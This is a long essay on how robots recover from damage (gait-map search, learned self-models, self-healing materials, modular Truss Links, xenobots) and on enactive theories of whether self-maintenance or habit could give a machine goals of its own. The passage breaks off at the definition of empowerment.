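The researchers also tested two versions of the program that chose movements at random. These found the correct arrangement of limbs in 7 and 8 of 30 experiments, compared with 13 for the original version. With so few experiments, that gap could be due to chance. The results after damage are more convincing, because the random versions misjudged the leg by 5.6 and 4.6 cm. However, every damage test started from the best of the 30 earlier models, which the researchers picked by how closely the competing models agreed. A robot could make the same check,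 but working alone it would first have to model itself many times.

Self-modelling also needs a lot of computing. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) reports that its own version of self-modelling took a median of 250 minutes and 25 physical tests. The faster method it proposes also used 25 tests but took 19 minutes, so most of the 250 minutes was probably computing time.

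### Finding another way to walk

The six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) finds out which gaits still work without diagnosing what has broken.

Before the robot is used, a program simulates millions of gaits on an intact body and stores the fastest of each kind in a map. The program sorts gaits by the fraction of time each leg touches the ground, using five values from 0 to 1. Six legs give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the map contains gaits for about 13,000 of them. Some gaits hardly use the middle left leg, for example, and are useful if that leg breaks.

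The robot estimates its speed with a depth camera. When it slows down, the program picks a gait whose predicted speed is high or uncertain, tries it and measures the result. It then revises its predictions for that gait and similar ones. Suppose the best gait has a predicted speed of 0.40 metres a second, but the damaged robot manages only 0.10. The program lowers its predictions for similar gaits, and the highest remaining prediction is 0.30. If the next gait reaches 0.28, the search ends, because the program accepts any speed above 90 per cent of the highest remaining prediction.

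The researchers ran 40 trials of the whole procedure in each of six conditions. The median speeds, in metres a second, were as follows:

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the search | Share of undamaged speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 100% |
| One leg half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 | 75% |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 69% |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 66% |
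| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 53% |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 94% |

With the four kinds of damage, the search took a median of 66 seconds and 8 tests. One run in twenty took longer than 134 seconds, so the paper's claim of "less than two minutes" is true of most runs but not all. A robotic arm with eight joints also learned to reach its target after 14 kinds of damage, usually within 30 seconds.

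This recovery is close to what Ashby called ultrastability, except that walking speed replaces the essential variable and a map replaces random settings. Di Paolo's light-seeking robots recovered without a map, by changing the connections between their neurons until the neurons' activity was back in range. In both cases the designer chose the quantity that triggers the change, and walking slowly brings a robot no closer to destruction than walking fast.

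A gait that works in a short test may also fail later, as Kim (2026) points out in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*. Kim simulated 108 cases of damage to a six-legged robot and used a method that predicts how each gait will hold up over repeated use. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method's final gaits scored 0.106 higher than those of a simplified version of Cully's method and 0.086 higher than those of a robot that did not adapt. The simplified version therefore did slightly worse than not adapting. It had only 24 gaits to choose from, so this is weak evidence against the original, but it shows that searching for a new gait can leave a robot worse off. Even with Kim's method, scores stayed low when the robot had lost all or part of a leg.

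In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one neural network in simulation on a wide variety of randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. The network uses neither a map nor an explicit model of the body, and bases its commands on what has happened over many seconds, including earlier falls. When the researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, it switched to walking on the other three legs, although its training had not included this fault.

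### Learning a body from video

More recent self-models are learned from camera images. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, placed one ordinary camera a metre from an arm with four joints and took 12,000 pictures as it moved. They used 10,000 of them to train a neural network to predict, from the arm's joint angles, whether the arm occupies a given point in space. A program combined these predictions into the silhouette that the camera should see, and training reduced the difference between the predicted and real silhouettes, so nobody had to label which points the arm occupied. The finished model let the arm plan movements around obstacles.

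To imitate damage, the researchers fitted the arm with a bent, 3D-printed link. The predicted silhouettes no longer matched the camera's pictures, and a robot could use this mismatch to detect that something had changed. Training the model further on pictures of the bent arm restored the match, but the link stayed bent.

Chen and Tan (2026) warn in *Analytic Robot Self-Model* that a model can also get distances wrong when it matches the pictures. They added a small number of measured positions of the arm's tip. On a real arm with six joints, their model predicted the tip's position with a median error of 6.4 mm, while the arm's standard model was off by 11.7 mm even after calibration.

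A robot that learns from video also needs to know which body in the picture is its own. Chen, Gao and colleagues solved this for a humanoid with 29 joints in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026). At any moment, the robot's joint readings fit one of the bodies in view, but they are unlikely to fit any body filmed at another time. Using only this difference, a network learned to pick out the robot's own body in more than 99 per cent of pictures, even when the other body was an identical robot in simulation. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose AI model, scored 62 per cent on the identical robots, where guessing would score about 50.

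The humanoid then used its self-model to reach for a small lamp, and its hand came close enough in 44 of 50 attempts. The self-model's accuracy depended heavily on picking the right body in the training pictures. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled half of them, the overlap between the predicted and real bodies fell from 0.90 to 0.11.

The "self" in these experiments is whichever body moves in step with a set of joint readings. A network given readings from a crane across the street could learn a model of the crane in the same way. A self-model can help a robot maintain its body, but it does not give the robot a reason to do so.

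### Materials that heal

Soft robots wear out faster than rigid ones, and some soft actuators last only hours or even minutes in continuous use. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) worked with a soft wrist made of plastic lattices. A program estimates the forces on the wrist from how it bends. Cutting the lattices with scissors, melting parts of them and repairing some with glue all made the estimates wrong.

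The program stores predictions for many typical patterns of damage. After new damage, it finds the mixture of these predictions that best fits a few seconds of new data. This requires a force sensor or a known weight for comparison. The program adapted in less than a minute and reduced the prediction error by 90 per cent. People had to glue the damaged parts, but the program treats a repair in the same way as damage because both change how the wrist bends.

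Self-healing polymers can close a cut without glue. In one type, the bonds that link the polymer chains can swap partners, so chains on opposite sides of a cut can join again where the surfaces touch. Other materials contain a liquid that leaks into the damaged area and hardens, while in some circuits droplets of liquid metal reconnect a broken path. Two reviews, *Bioinspired soft robotics* (2023) and *Solid-Liquid Composites for Soft Multifunctional Materials* (2021), give typical figures:

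| Trigger | Healing time | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Heating to 50–100 °C | 1 to 72 hours | Over 90% |
| Ultraviolet light | 30 seconds | About 100%, but limited where the damage affects function |
| Damage releases a liquid that hardens | Minutes to days | Commonly over 60%, sometimes 100% |
| Damage makes liquid metal reconnect a circuit | Immediate | Commonly over 80% for electronics |

*Bioinspired soft robotics* defines these efficiencies as stiffness after healing divided by stiffness before damage. A part with 90 per cent efficiency has therefore regained 90 per cent of its stiffness, but it may have regained less of its strength and could tear sooner than before.

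Heating also takes energy that a small robot may not have. A 5-watt heater keeping a damaged part warm for 24 hours would use 120 Wh, or three full charges of the 40 Wh battery in the earlier energy budget. *Ultra-stretchable and Self-Healable Vitrimers with Tuneable Damping and Mechanical Response* (2025) describes a partly cured polymer that needs no heater because it heals at room temperature, without water or solvent. After 24 hours, the cut was hard to see. The fully cured version may need heat.

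Such a material heals through its own chemistry, regardless of what the robot does, so a strip removed from the robot would close a cut just as well. It also cannot replace what has worn away, whereas skin fills a wound with new cells.

### Growing by taking in other robots

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, built robots that can add and replace whole parts. Each part, called a Truss Link, is a bar that stretches from 28 to 43 cm. It contains two motors, batteries and a small computer, and magnets at its ends let it join other links from almost any angle.

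In the main experiment, three links formed a triangle and three others formed a star. The two shapes joined into a flat, diamond-shaped robot with a tail. This robot crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move down a slope about two thirds faster.

People made the links from bought components, and the materials for each link cost more than $200. An operator controlled all the physical experiments from a keyboard, either moving chosen links or starting pre-programmed sequences. Folding the tetrahedron took 37 attempts, during which the researchers adjusted the surroundings and the operator learned the controls. The sixth attempt after the last adjustment succeeded. Of 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, 44.3 per cent produced the diamond with a tail, but none produced the tetrahedron.

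The robots could also recover from some kinds of damage. When they fell from a 30 cm ledge and came apart, the operator could sometimes steer the pieces back together, though several attempts failed. In another test, a seven-link robot replaced a dead link. When a link's battery runs low, the link contracts completely, which pulls back its magnets and detaches it. The robot dropped the dead link, picked up a spare and walked on, again under human control and with the help of a slope.

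Wyder and colleagues call this "robot metabolism" if the robots receive only energy and robot parts from outside and get physical help only from robots of the same kind. They compare the modules to the 20 or so amino acids from which organisms build proteins. A defender could add that people also have to get some of their amino acids from food.

The comparison between Truss Links and amino acids fails because each link arrives with its own motors, power and control, so it resembles a whole cell more than a molecule of food. Our bodies use amino acids to make the enzymes and muscles that obtain and process more of them, but no arrangement of links can make a motor or a magnet. The robots can rearrange working links but cannot increase their number. If half of the remaining links failed each year, a stock of 100 would fall below seven after four years, too few to build one robot with a walking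 stick.

### Who makes the parts that do the repairing?

None of these robots makes the parts that carry out its repairs. People made the computers that search for new gaits, the cameras that reveal a bent link and the motors that lift a spare part into place. If one of these fails, the robot cannot make another. RepRap, a 3D printer first designed at the University of Bath, comes closer because it can print many of its own plastic parts, but people have to supply its motors and electronics and assemble the machine.

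Bongard later worked with Sam Kriegman and the biologists Douglas Blackiston and Michael Levin on xenobots, machines made of living cells that are less than a millimetre across and move around in a dish. A computer program designed some of their shapes, and a person then built them from frog embryo cells. Xenobots can close deep cuts without a repair program, because the cells can reseal their membranes, stick together again and make the proteins needed for both.

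An EcoBot also contained living cells, but its bacteria maintained only themselves while the pumps and motors wore out. A xenobot's body consists entirely of cells, so when they repair themselves, they repair the machine. Unless someone feeds them, they can do this for only a week or two, because they live on yolk from the egg.

In 2021 the same group reported that some xenobots pushed loose frog cells into piles, and that some of the piles developed into new xenobots. Like the Truss Links, the xenobots needed people to supply ready-made units, but each frog cell had made its own membrane and enzymes and could keep replacing them. The designers chose the xenobots' shape but did not design their ability to heal, which came from the frog cells.

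## Why do enactive theorists say that regulating behaviour is not enough?

Enactive theorists argue that a robot has no goals of its own if it cannot make its own parts, however well it manages its charge or recovers its gait. Their argument starts from Hans Jonas's criticism of cybernetics, the science of control and feedback to which Ashby's homeostat belonged.

### A torpedo and an organism

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, in which a system detects how far it is from a target and acts to reduce the difference. A homing torpedo, for example, detects when a ship turns and corrects its course. Jonas asked whether the torpedo was a whole that could have a purpose, or only a detector joined to a rudder. In a passage that Froese and Ziemke quote, he concluded that "sentience and motility alone are not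 enough for purposive action". He thought there also had to be something between the sensing and the moving that was concerned about the outcome.

Jonas traced this concern to metabolism. "A feedback mechanism may be going, or may be at rest", he wrote, and the machine exists either way. An organism exists only as long as it keeps going, as a bacterium does by constantly replacing its parts.

Hans Jonas called the organism's situation "needful freedom". A bacterium can exchange any of its atoms for others and remain the same bacterium, but it needs a steady supply of new ones. A torpedo consists of particular pieces of metal and remains a torpedo without replacing them.

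Froese and Ziemke find earlier versions of this contrast in Immanuel Kant and the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. Kant called a tree both cause and effect of itself because its parts produce and preserve one another, whereas the parts of a watch serve one another but don't produce one another. Von Uexküll added that a watchmaker has to make the hands and wheels before putting them together, while a newt grows its organs from a single cell.

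### Two kinds of autonomy

Roboticists usually call a robot autonomous if it copes without human help. In 2007 Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo distinguished this behavioural autonomy from constitutive autonomy. A system has behavioural autonomy if it can act robustly and flexibly without outside control, regardless of what made or maintains it. It has constitutive autonomy if it generates its own identity through operational closure under precarious conditions, as when a cell's reactions and membrane keep each other going.

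Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, plot the two kinds of autonomy on a chart, with behaviour on one axis and self-generation on the other. A robot moves along the behavioural axis as it needs less help and sets more of its own goals. Walker S2, a humanoid that swaps its own batteries, is further along than a robot that someone has to plug in. Both stay at the bottom of the chart because neither generates itself to any degree. The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola* is close to the opposite case. It makes its own parts, but it has little ability to adapt its behaviour because its surroundings, inside the cells of aphids, are so constant.

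In most organisms, constitutive and behavioural autonomy support each other. Vernon and colleagues point out that living things are easily damaged and run down without a supply of energy and matter, so they have to act to secure the conditions they need to maintain themselves. Froese and Ziemke go further, arguing that constitutive autonomy entails behavioural autonomy, because a system that generates its own identity also determines what can count as an interaction with its surroundings. The example of *Buchnera* suggests that constitutive autonomy may entail very little behaviour.

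For an engineer, these are different design goals. A warehouse robot needs only behavioural autonomy, and Froese and Ziemke accept that lacking the other kind may not matter for practical purposes. They care about it because they want artificial systems that help explain how living things come to have goals.

### The argument step by step

Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. People and other living things have a point of view from which some events matter.
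2. Sensing and acting in a feedback loop are not enough to give a system such a point of view.
3. A system has goals of its own only if it has constitutive autonomy.
4. A system can treat some events as better than others only if it also has adaptivity.
5. Sense-making therefore requires both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity.

The enactive argument starts from von Uexküll. We experience the world as meaningful and ourselves as acting for reasons, and we perceive other animals as agents too. On this view, it is therefore reasonable to suppose that animals act in a world that is meaningful to them. This argument from analogy does not by itself establish which feature of living things makes their world meaningful.

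The claim about feedback is based on examples such as torpedoes and thermostats, whose targets come from a designer or user. Adding a designed value system, such as an input labelled "hunger", only complicates the path from sensors to motors.

Jonas's contrast supports the third step. If a system exists only through its own activity, that activity sets a standard for it, because some events let the activity continue and others end it. A robot's body lasts whether or not the robot does anything, so its activity sets no such standard.

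This standard is crude because a system either produces itself or does not, so every event it survives is equally acceptable. By this measure, a bacterium with enough food for an hour is doing as well as one with enough for a day. Adaptivity adds degrees of better and worse, because an adaptive bacterium can respond to a falling sugar level as worse than a rising one.

Froese and Ziemke present these two requirements as necessary but not sufficient for intentional agency, and they expect later work to add more. A machine that met both might therefore still not be an intentional agent.

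### The robot on the table

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart argued in 2004 that cognition does not require autopoiesis. They called a system cognitive if its sensations trigger actions in a way that satisfies a "viability constraint", a term they deliberately left vague. Their example was an imaginary robot that must keep moving on a table without falling off the edge. If it succeeds, it counts as cognitive, although it makes none of its own parts.

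Such a robot could even be adaptive. Suppose it measures its distance from the edge and how fast it is approaching. If it is 20 cm away and moving at 5 cm a second, it has four seconds before it falls. If it turns whenever it has less than three seconds left, it responds to where it is heading as well as where it is, as Di Paolo's definition requires.

Froese and Ziemke reply that an experimenter could add a limit by declaring that the robot must also stay on one side of the table. The robot would then meet Bourgine and Stewart's definition of cognitive for as long as it happened to stay on that side. It would stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, even though crossing matters only to the experimenter and makes no difference to the robot.

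This shows that the definition is too generous, but not that every limit on a robot is as arbitrary as a line across a table. A fall from the table's edge could smash the robot's wheels, whether or not anyone had declared the edge a limit. Bourgine and Stewart could therefore restrict their definition to limits that a system cannot cross without losing its ability to sense and act. That would rule out the line but keep the edge, so the robot would still count as cognitive even though it does not produce itself. To exclude the robot, Froese and Ziemke need Jonas's further claim that destruction matters only to something that exists through its own activity.

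They also object to Bourgine and Stewart's definition of an action as an interaction that changes a system's surroundings or its relation to them. A gust of wind that blows the robot across the table also changes its relation to its surroundings, so the definition does not separate what the robot does from what happens to it. Froese and Ziemke follow Di Paolo in reserving "behaviour" for cases in which a system regulates its own interactions. They add that regulation needs a centre, which only a self-generated identity can provide. However, the robot that turns back with three seconds to spare does seem to regulate its interactions, even though its centre is a body that someone built.

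Bourgine and Stewart also described the reverse case, a simulated cell that produces itself but cannot meaningfully be said to sense or act. Molecules of raw material drift in through a spherical membrane and combine in pairs on its inner surface to form building blocks, which cannot pass back out through intact membrane. The membrane keeps decaying in places, leaving holes, and a building block that hits a hole repairs it. If a hole grows too large, building blocks can escape through it before repairing it. Froese and Ziemke accept the cell as a model of constitutive autonomy, and it fits their view that self-production without adaptivity is not enough for sense-making.

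### The hard problem of enactive AI

Froese and Ziemke turn their two requirements into design principles. The first is that a system "must be capable of generating its own systemic identity at some level of description". The second is that it must actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint.

Engineers can already meet a weak version of the principle about regulation, in which the designer sets the limits. Di Paolo's light-seeking robots, for example, change their own neural connections when a neuron's activity leaves a range that he chose. The principle about identity is much harder to meet. Froese and Ziemke call it the "hard problem" of enactive AI and think it appears to rule out the two most popular ways of making autonomous robots, direct design and artificial evolution.

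Direct design fails because a designer who assembles a robot has already decided what the robot is. Froese and Ziemke instead propose designing an environment in which an agent forms by itself and then behaves as desired. They call this "second-order emergence" because the designer is one step further from the behaviour than in ordinary robotics.

Artificial evolution does not account for self-production because it needs individuals to test and copy. Floreano and Mondada's program evolved thousands of controllers, but they all ran on the same factory-made Khepera robot. Natural selection also requires organisms that already maintain themselves and reproduce, so it can modify self-production but cannot explain how self-production began.

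This objection works against evolving a controller for a ready-made body. It less clearly rules out evolving the rules of an artificial chemistry and selecting those under which cells form and last. Froese and Ziemke want the designer to have no direct influence on the agent, but somebody would still have to choose the ingredients and conditions. In practice, then, the approaches differ in how much the designer leaves open.

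Solving the problem would also make machines more robust. An ordinary homeostatic device keeps one quantity stable but does not maintain itself, so a thermostat cannot mend its own broken lever. A cell that maintains its whole organisation also renews the enzymes and pumps that do the maintaining.

The nearest attempts come from artificial life. Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki modified an early computer model of autopoiesis so that pieces of a simulated cell's membrane could shift, join and drop out. In uniform surroundings, the cell wandered at random. When one side had more raw material, the cell moved toward it, because its membrane broke and mended more often on the opposite side. Rounder cells moved faster than spiky ones. Nobody had programmed the cell to seek raw material, and Froese and Ziemke treat it as a minimal model of a system with goals of its own.

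They sort artificial systems by whether a system has to generate itself and by how it interacts with its surroundings. Their scheme gives the following examples:

| | Exists whether or not it is active | Exists only through its own activity |
|---|---|---|
| Interacts very little | Expert systems, which apply stored rules to a user's questions | Bourgine and Stewart's simulated cell |
| Senses and acts | Grey Walter's tortoises | Ikegami and Suzuki's moving cell |
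| Regulates how it senses and acts | Di Paolo's light-seeking robots | None by 2009 |

The moving cell does not fill the empty place because it cannot adjust how it follows the food. Froese and Ziemke suggest letting the cell control how readily pieces leave its membrane, which would change its shape and so its speed. Both cells are also simulations, and enactive theorists disagree about whether a simulation of a self-producing system can itself be self-producing. Froese and Ziemke use such models to clarify the theory, not to create life.

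The words "at some level of description" in the principle about identity allow other candidates. Froese and Ziemke suggest that if a robot like EcoBot-II gathered its own food, the loop between its foraging and its microbes, rather than the robot, might be constitutively autonomous. They add that nobody yet knows how to identify such a system outside chemistry.

### Is autopoiesis a form of ultrastability?

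Maturana and Varela cited Ashby in their early work, and theorists disagree about how much of his thinking they adopted. If autopoiesis is only a version of ultrastability, the homeostat is closer to a living thing than Jonas's contrast suggests.

In *Life After Ashby* (2010), Froese and Stewart trace several weaknesses of the original concept of autopoiesis to the abstract systems theory behind it, with Ashby's cybernetics as the prime example. His influence shows in an early statement that what a system is made of is "irrelevant", a word borrowed from him, and in a reference to ultrastability in an essay Maturana published in 1970. Froese and Stewart also consider a robot that repairs itself when damaged and otherwise stays as it is. Such a robot might count as autopoietic on an Ashbyan reading, but they want to restrict autopoiesis to chemical self-production far from equilibrium, in systems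 that need a constant flow of energy and matter to avoid running down.

Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, reject this account of where autopoiesis came from. They point out that Maturana's remark about ultrastability concerns the nervous system, not the whole organism. Neurons affect one another's activity without producing one another, much as the homeostat's units send each other currents. Autopoiesis, by contrast, concerns how an organism produces its components.

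They also argue that Ashby and Maturana meant different things by "organisation". Ashby meant the rule that takes a machine from one state to the next while its parts stay the same, whereas Maturana and Varela meant a network of processes that make, transform and break down the parts. A cell's components also keep decaying even in calm surroundings, so a robot that acts only when damaged is a poor example of autopoiesis. Bich and Arnellos take the word "irrelevant" to cover only those properties of the material that play no part in the network.

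Maturana treated autopoiesis as homeostasis of the whole organisation, which gives Froese and Stewart some support, though Bich and Arnellos regard "homeostasis" as an unfortunate choice of word. But Bich and Arnellos have the better case on the main question, and Ashby's definition of ultrastability is another reason to agree with them. An ultrastable system begins its search after an essential variable has left its limits, so it must still be working at that point. If the essential variable is the cell's whole organisation, a cell that has lost it no longer exists and cannot search. A cell could be ultrastable only with respect to a variable that can leave its limits before the organisation is lost, such as acidity.

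The two sides partly agree. Bich and Arnellos also find the original theory too abstract and say it leaves energy and adaptive behaviour undeveloped. Neither side's account of autopoiesis would cover the homeostat or a robot built from Truss Links, because their parts come ready-made. The two sides may differ over future machines. Bich and Arnellos would accept components other than molecules if these could transform and produce one another as molecules do.

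### Does making oneself create a purpose?

A candle flame also exists only through its own activity. Its heat melts and vaporises wax, and the burning vapour produces more heat. If either process stops, so does the other. Yet people don't normally say that a flame consumes wax to preserve itself, or that it values oxygen. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, use this example to ask why we should describe living things in terms of purposes and values when we don't describe other natural processes that way.

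Villalobos and Ward compare the enactive approach with Maturana's autopoietic theory. Both describe an organism and its surroundings as continually affecting each other. What an animal senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses, so neither comes first unless an observer chooses to start with it. Maturana's theory treats organisms as natural systems for which nothing is good or bad, but enactive theorists conclude that the organism has a perspective from which its surroundings are meaningful. Villalobos and Ward argue that this conclusion does not follow from the mutual influence between organism and surroundings, which is part of both theories. They trace it to what they call an "existentialist" attitude, which starts from our own experience of being alive and extends it to other organisms. They allow that enactive theorists might justify the attitude in another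 way.

An enactive theorist can answer that a flame does not make a membrane or its own wick, and does nothing to avert a coming shortage of wax. These differences separate the flame from a bacterium, but they do not fully meet the objection. A membrane and a means of regulation are more physical processes, and one can still ask why adding them should make anything good or bad for the system.

Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that the link between metabolism and a meaningful perspective is not logically necessary, and that it does not explain why there is anything it is like to be an organism. They ask readers to judge the proposed link by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

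That is a reasonable standard, but there is a rival account of purpose. Many biologists treat talk of an animal's purposes as shorthand for its evolutionary history. The animal behaves as if it wanted food because its ancestors left more offspring by behaving that way. Froese and Ziemke object that such a history cannot make a goal the animal's own. They also call the view self-defeating when we apply it to ourselves, because if outside causes fully explain what we do, we cannot accept a theory for genuine reasons. The second objection is weak, since a history of selection need not stop people from recognising a good argument, just as being made in a factory does not stop a calculator from adding correctly.

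The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a robot has goals just because it regulates itself well, but it does not show that only self-producing systems can have goals. Even some enactive theorists have considered whether habits could give a non-living system an identity to maintain.

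## Could a robot have habits of its own to maintain without being alive?

Nobody has built a robot that makes its own parts, but Di Paolo proposed that a robot need not conserve a life, so long as it conserves "a way of life". *The Problem of Meaning* recounts his suggestion to give robots the means to acquire habits, which they would then have to maintain.

Much of what guides an organism's behaviour doesn't follow from its need to survive. For example, a commuter who could take either of two streets to work usually takes the same one every day. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* notes that when several movements would reach a goal equally well, people prefer the one that is habitual and comfortable. Some habits, such as smoking, even harm the person who has them.

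A habit can also sustain itself. Each cigarette makes the next more likely, and a smoker who abstains for long enough may lose the habit. This kind of self-maintenance in patterns of sensing and moving is called sensorimotor autonomy. The nerves, muscles and surroundings that make a pattern possible come to depend on its regular performance, so the pattern dies out without practice. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* compares the habit, as the basic unit of cognitive life, to the autopoietic cell. The reasoning is that if a bacterium has norms because it must keep itself going, a habit that must keep itself going could supply norms too, even in a factory-built robot.

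### A robot that prefers one light

In *Toward Spinozist Robotics* (2007), Iizuka and Di Paolo tried to give a simulated robot a preference without storing it in a module labelled "Motivation". They defined preference as the strength of an agent's commitment to a choice, measured by how well the choice withstands disturbance. The title refers to Spinoza's doctrine that each thing strives to persevere in its being. In the robot, what persists is a pattern of neural connections.

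The model extends Di Paolo's earlier robots, which recovered from swapped sensors by changing their connections whenever a neuron left its stable range. The new robot had ten neurons and separate sensors for two kinds of light, A and B. Each of its four internal neurons had two stable firing-rate ranges instead of one, 0.15 to 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.85, and the neuron's incoming connections changed only when its firing rate was outside both. Iizuka and Di Paolo linked one range of each neuron to light A and the other to light B. During artificial evolution, robots scored well if they reached the correct light with their neurons in the matching ranges. When both lights were on, one blinked and the steady one was correct.

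After evolution, the researchers showed one successful robot 100 pairs of steady lights, so no cue favoured either. It always went to one of the two and changed its preference only four times. Over 100 runs, lasting changes of preference averaged 1.16 per 100 pairs. When the researchers stopped the connections from changing, the robot kept going to the same light for the rest of the test.

Other tests changed the lights while the robot was on its way to light A, a journey of about 750 time steps. If the lights swapped places early on, the robot usually turned and followed A. After about step 350, it was so close to A's original position that the strong light from B, now there, drew it in. When A was removed and B stayed in place, the robot did not go to B for most removal times, although evolution had rewarded it for approaching any light that appeared alone. This is the best evidence that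 something inside the robot sustained the preference.

Iizuka and Di Paolo also restarted the robot many times from the same internal state, with the lights in different positions. At the 20th pair, it went to B almost wherever the lights were. At the 25th, its choice depended on their positions, and by the 50th it was firmly committed to A. The robot therefore alternated between periods of commitment and periods when the lights' positions could change its choice. When every new pair appeared at the same angles to the robot, lasting changes in preference fell from 1.16 to 0.25 per 100 pairs, so varying the lights' positions also helped to change its preferences.

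This robot ignored light B, as a robot with a broken sensor would, but it later regained its response by changing its own connections. Wood and Di Paolo used the same two-range mechanism to reproduce a well-known error in infants, who look for a toy where they have searched before rather than where they have just seen someone hide it.

The preference is still not a habit that needs upkeep. Approaching A keeps the neurons in range, which leaves the connections unchanged, but the connections would not decay if the robot stopped approaching A. The designers also set both ranges and tied each to a light. Iizuka and Di Paolo concede that this severely limits the robot's autonomy, and say that a robot whose own activity produced the ranges would be creating its own goals. They also do not claim that their robot appreciates the value of what it chooses.

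### Paths that grow over

In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) built a controller in which unused patterns fade. They compare a pattern to a footpath across grass. People follow the path because the grass there is short, and their walking keeps it short.

The controller tracks the robot's sensor readings and motor speeds, which together make up its sensorimotor state. As this state changes, the controller creates "nodes", each recording a state and the direction in which it was changing. When the robot comes close to a recorded state again, the controller changes the motors as they changed before. It also steers the robot towards familiar states. If several nodes are nearby, it averages them, giving more influence to those that are closer and have more weight.

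A node's weight w changes according to

dw/dt = −1 + 10d, where d = 2 / (1 + e^(1000r²)).

Here r is the distance between the node and the robot's current state, with every sensor and motor scaled to run from 0 to 1. At the node, d is 1 and the weight rises by 9 per unit of time. Once r exceeds about 0.054 the weight falls, and far from the node it falls by 1 per unit of time. A node therefore keeps a constant weight only if d averages 0.1, for example if the robot spends a tenth of its time exactly at the node and the rest far from it. A new node loses about 85 per cent of its influence if the robot stays far from it for 1,000 time units.

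In one experiment, a separate program drove simulated robots, each with two wheels and two light sensors, for 100 time units, making some head straight for a lamp, some weave towards it and others keep away. Then the habit-forming controller took over. Every 50 time units the researchers moved each robot to a random place, but it went on behaving much as it had in training, long after unvisited nodes would have lost most of their influence. Avoiding the lamp persisted just as well as approaching it, so persistence did not depend on the light being useful to the robot.

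Habits also formed without training, from 5,000 randomly generated nodes. But the controller cannot turn every behavior into a habit. For example, it could not learn to swing widely for ten seconds and then narrowly for ten, because nothing in its sensors or motors indicates when to switch.

In *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2022) studied how a robot's senses shape the habits it forms. They wanted to understand how a robot could come to have problems of its own before asking how well it solves them. Their robots, again simulated, shared an arena with a source that moved in a circle. Ten robots had directional light sensors, and ten had "auditory" sensors that registered only how fast the source was approaching or receding, like the changing pitch of a passing siren. The robots moved at random when they were in unfamiliar states.

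In this version, the robot could forget a node completely. A new node had a weight of 1,000, lost 5 per time unit and stopped having any influence at zero, so it lasted 200 time units unless the robot's state came near it. Practice could make it last much longer, because a nearby state added up to 2,000 per time unit. If d averaged only 0.01, a node would gain a net 15 per time unit. After 450 time units of practice it would have gained 6,750, which would take 1,350 time units without practice to lose.

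One robot with light sensors developed several patterns of behavior, chasing the moving light in some and avoiding it in others. For about 450 time units it drove in loops with squarish corners. It then dropped this pattern but briefly returned to it three times towards the end of the run.

Egbert and Barandiaran report that habits formed with one sense resembled each other more than they resembled habits formed with the other. That is plausible, since an auditory sensor gives the same reading at any distance from the source as long as the distance is constant. However, they analysed only one robot of each kind, chosen because it had varied habits and returned to old ones, and they identified the patterns by eye. Some of the other robots quickly settled permanently into a single pattern. The study is better evidence that such habits can form than of how often they do.

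### What is lost when a habit dies?

Di Paolo and Thompson's test for operational closure is to interfere with one process and see which others stop. Erasing a habit's nodes would stop the robot from repeating the pattern, and holding its wheels still would make most of the nodes fade. The movements and the nodes each disappear without the other, so the habit is arguably both closed and precarious. Di Paolo's light-seeking robots did not meet this standard because their neurons were not precarious.

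One can object that the nodes fade only because a line in the program subtracts 5 from their weights. If a programmer changed the 5 to 0, every habit would last indefinitely. A defender can correctly reply that a bacterium does not choose how fast its membrane decays either, but the bacterium has to do work to stop the decay, whereas the computer has to do work to make a node fade.

These habits also have only part of what adaptivity requires. When something pushes the robot off course, the controller steers it back towards familiar states. But nothing in the controller responds when a habit is fading from disuse. In the 2022 version, a node that is about to vanish has as much influence as a well-practised one at the same distance, and in the 2014 version it has less. Hunger, by contrast, grows stronger as an animal's reserves run down.

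When a habit ends, the robot keeps driving with its motors and sensors intact, and its random movements can form another habit, whereas a bacterium that dies cannot start again. So if the end of a habit is bad for anything, it is bad for the habit and not necessarily for the robot, just as giving up cigarettes ends a smoking habit without harming the smoker.

Defenders can answer that an agent's identity lies in its whole collection of habits. *The Problem of Meaning* quotes an enactive account in which situations matter partly because they contribute to "the stability and coherence of a sensorimotor repertoire". A robot that lost every habit would lose its way of life even though its body remained, as a person might after severe brain damage. The whole collection is a better candidate for something that belongs to the robot. But the habits would have to depend on one another to form a closed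 network, and a robot's alternating between them does not show that they do. An experimenter could test for this dependence by deleting the nodes of one habit and watching whether the others fade.

### Influence as a value

A different proposal looks for a value that any agent would have, whatever its habits. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, suggest empowerment, the measure of an agent's options that Christov-Moore and colleagues also favour. Its general definition allows for unreliable actions and sensors. If A is an agent's next action and S′ the sensor reading that follows, its empowerment in state s is

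E(s) = max I(S′; A).

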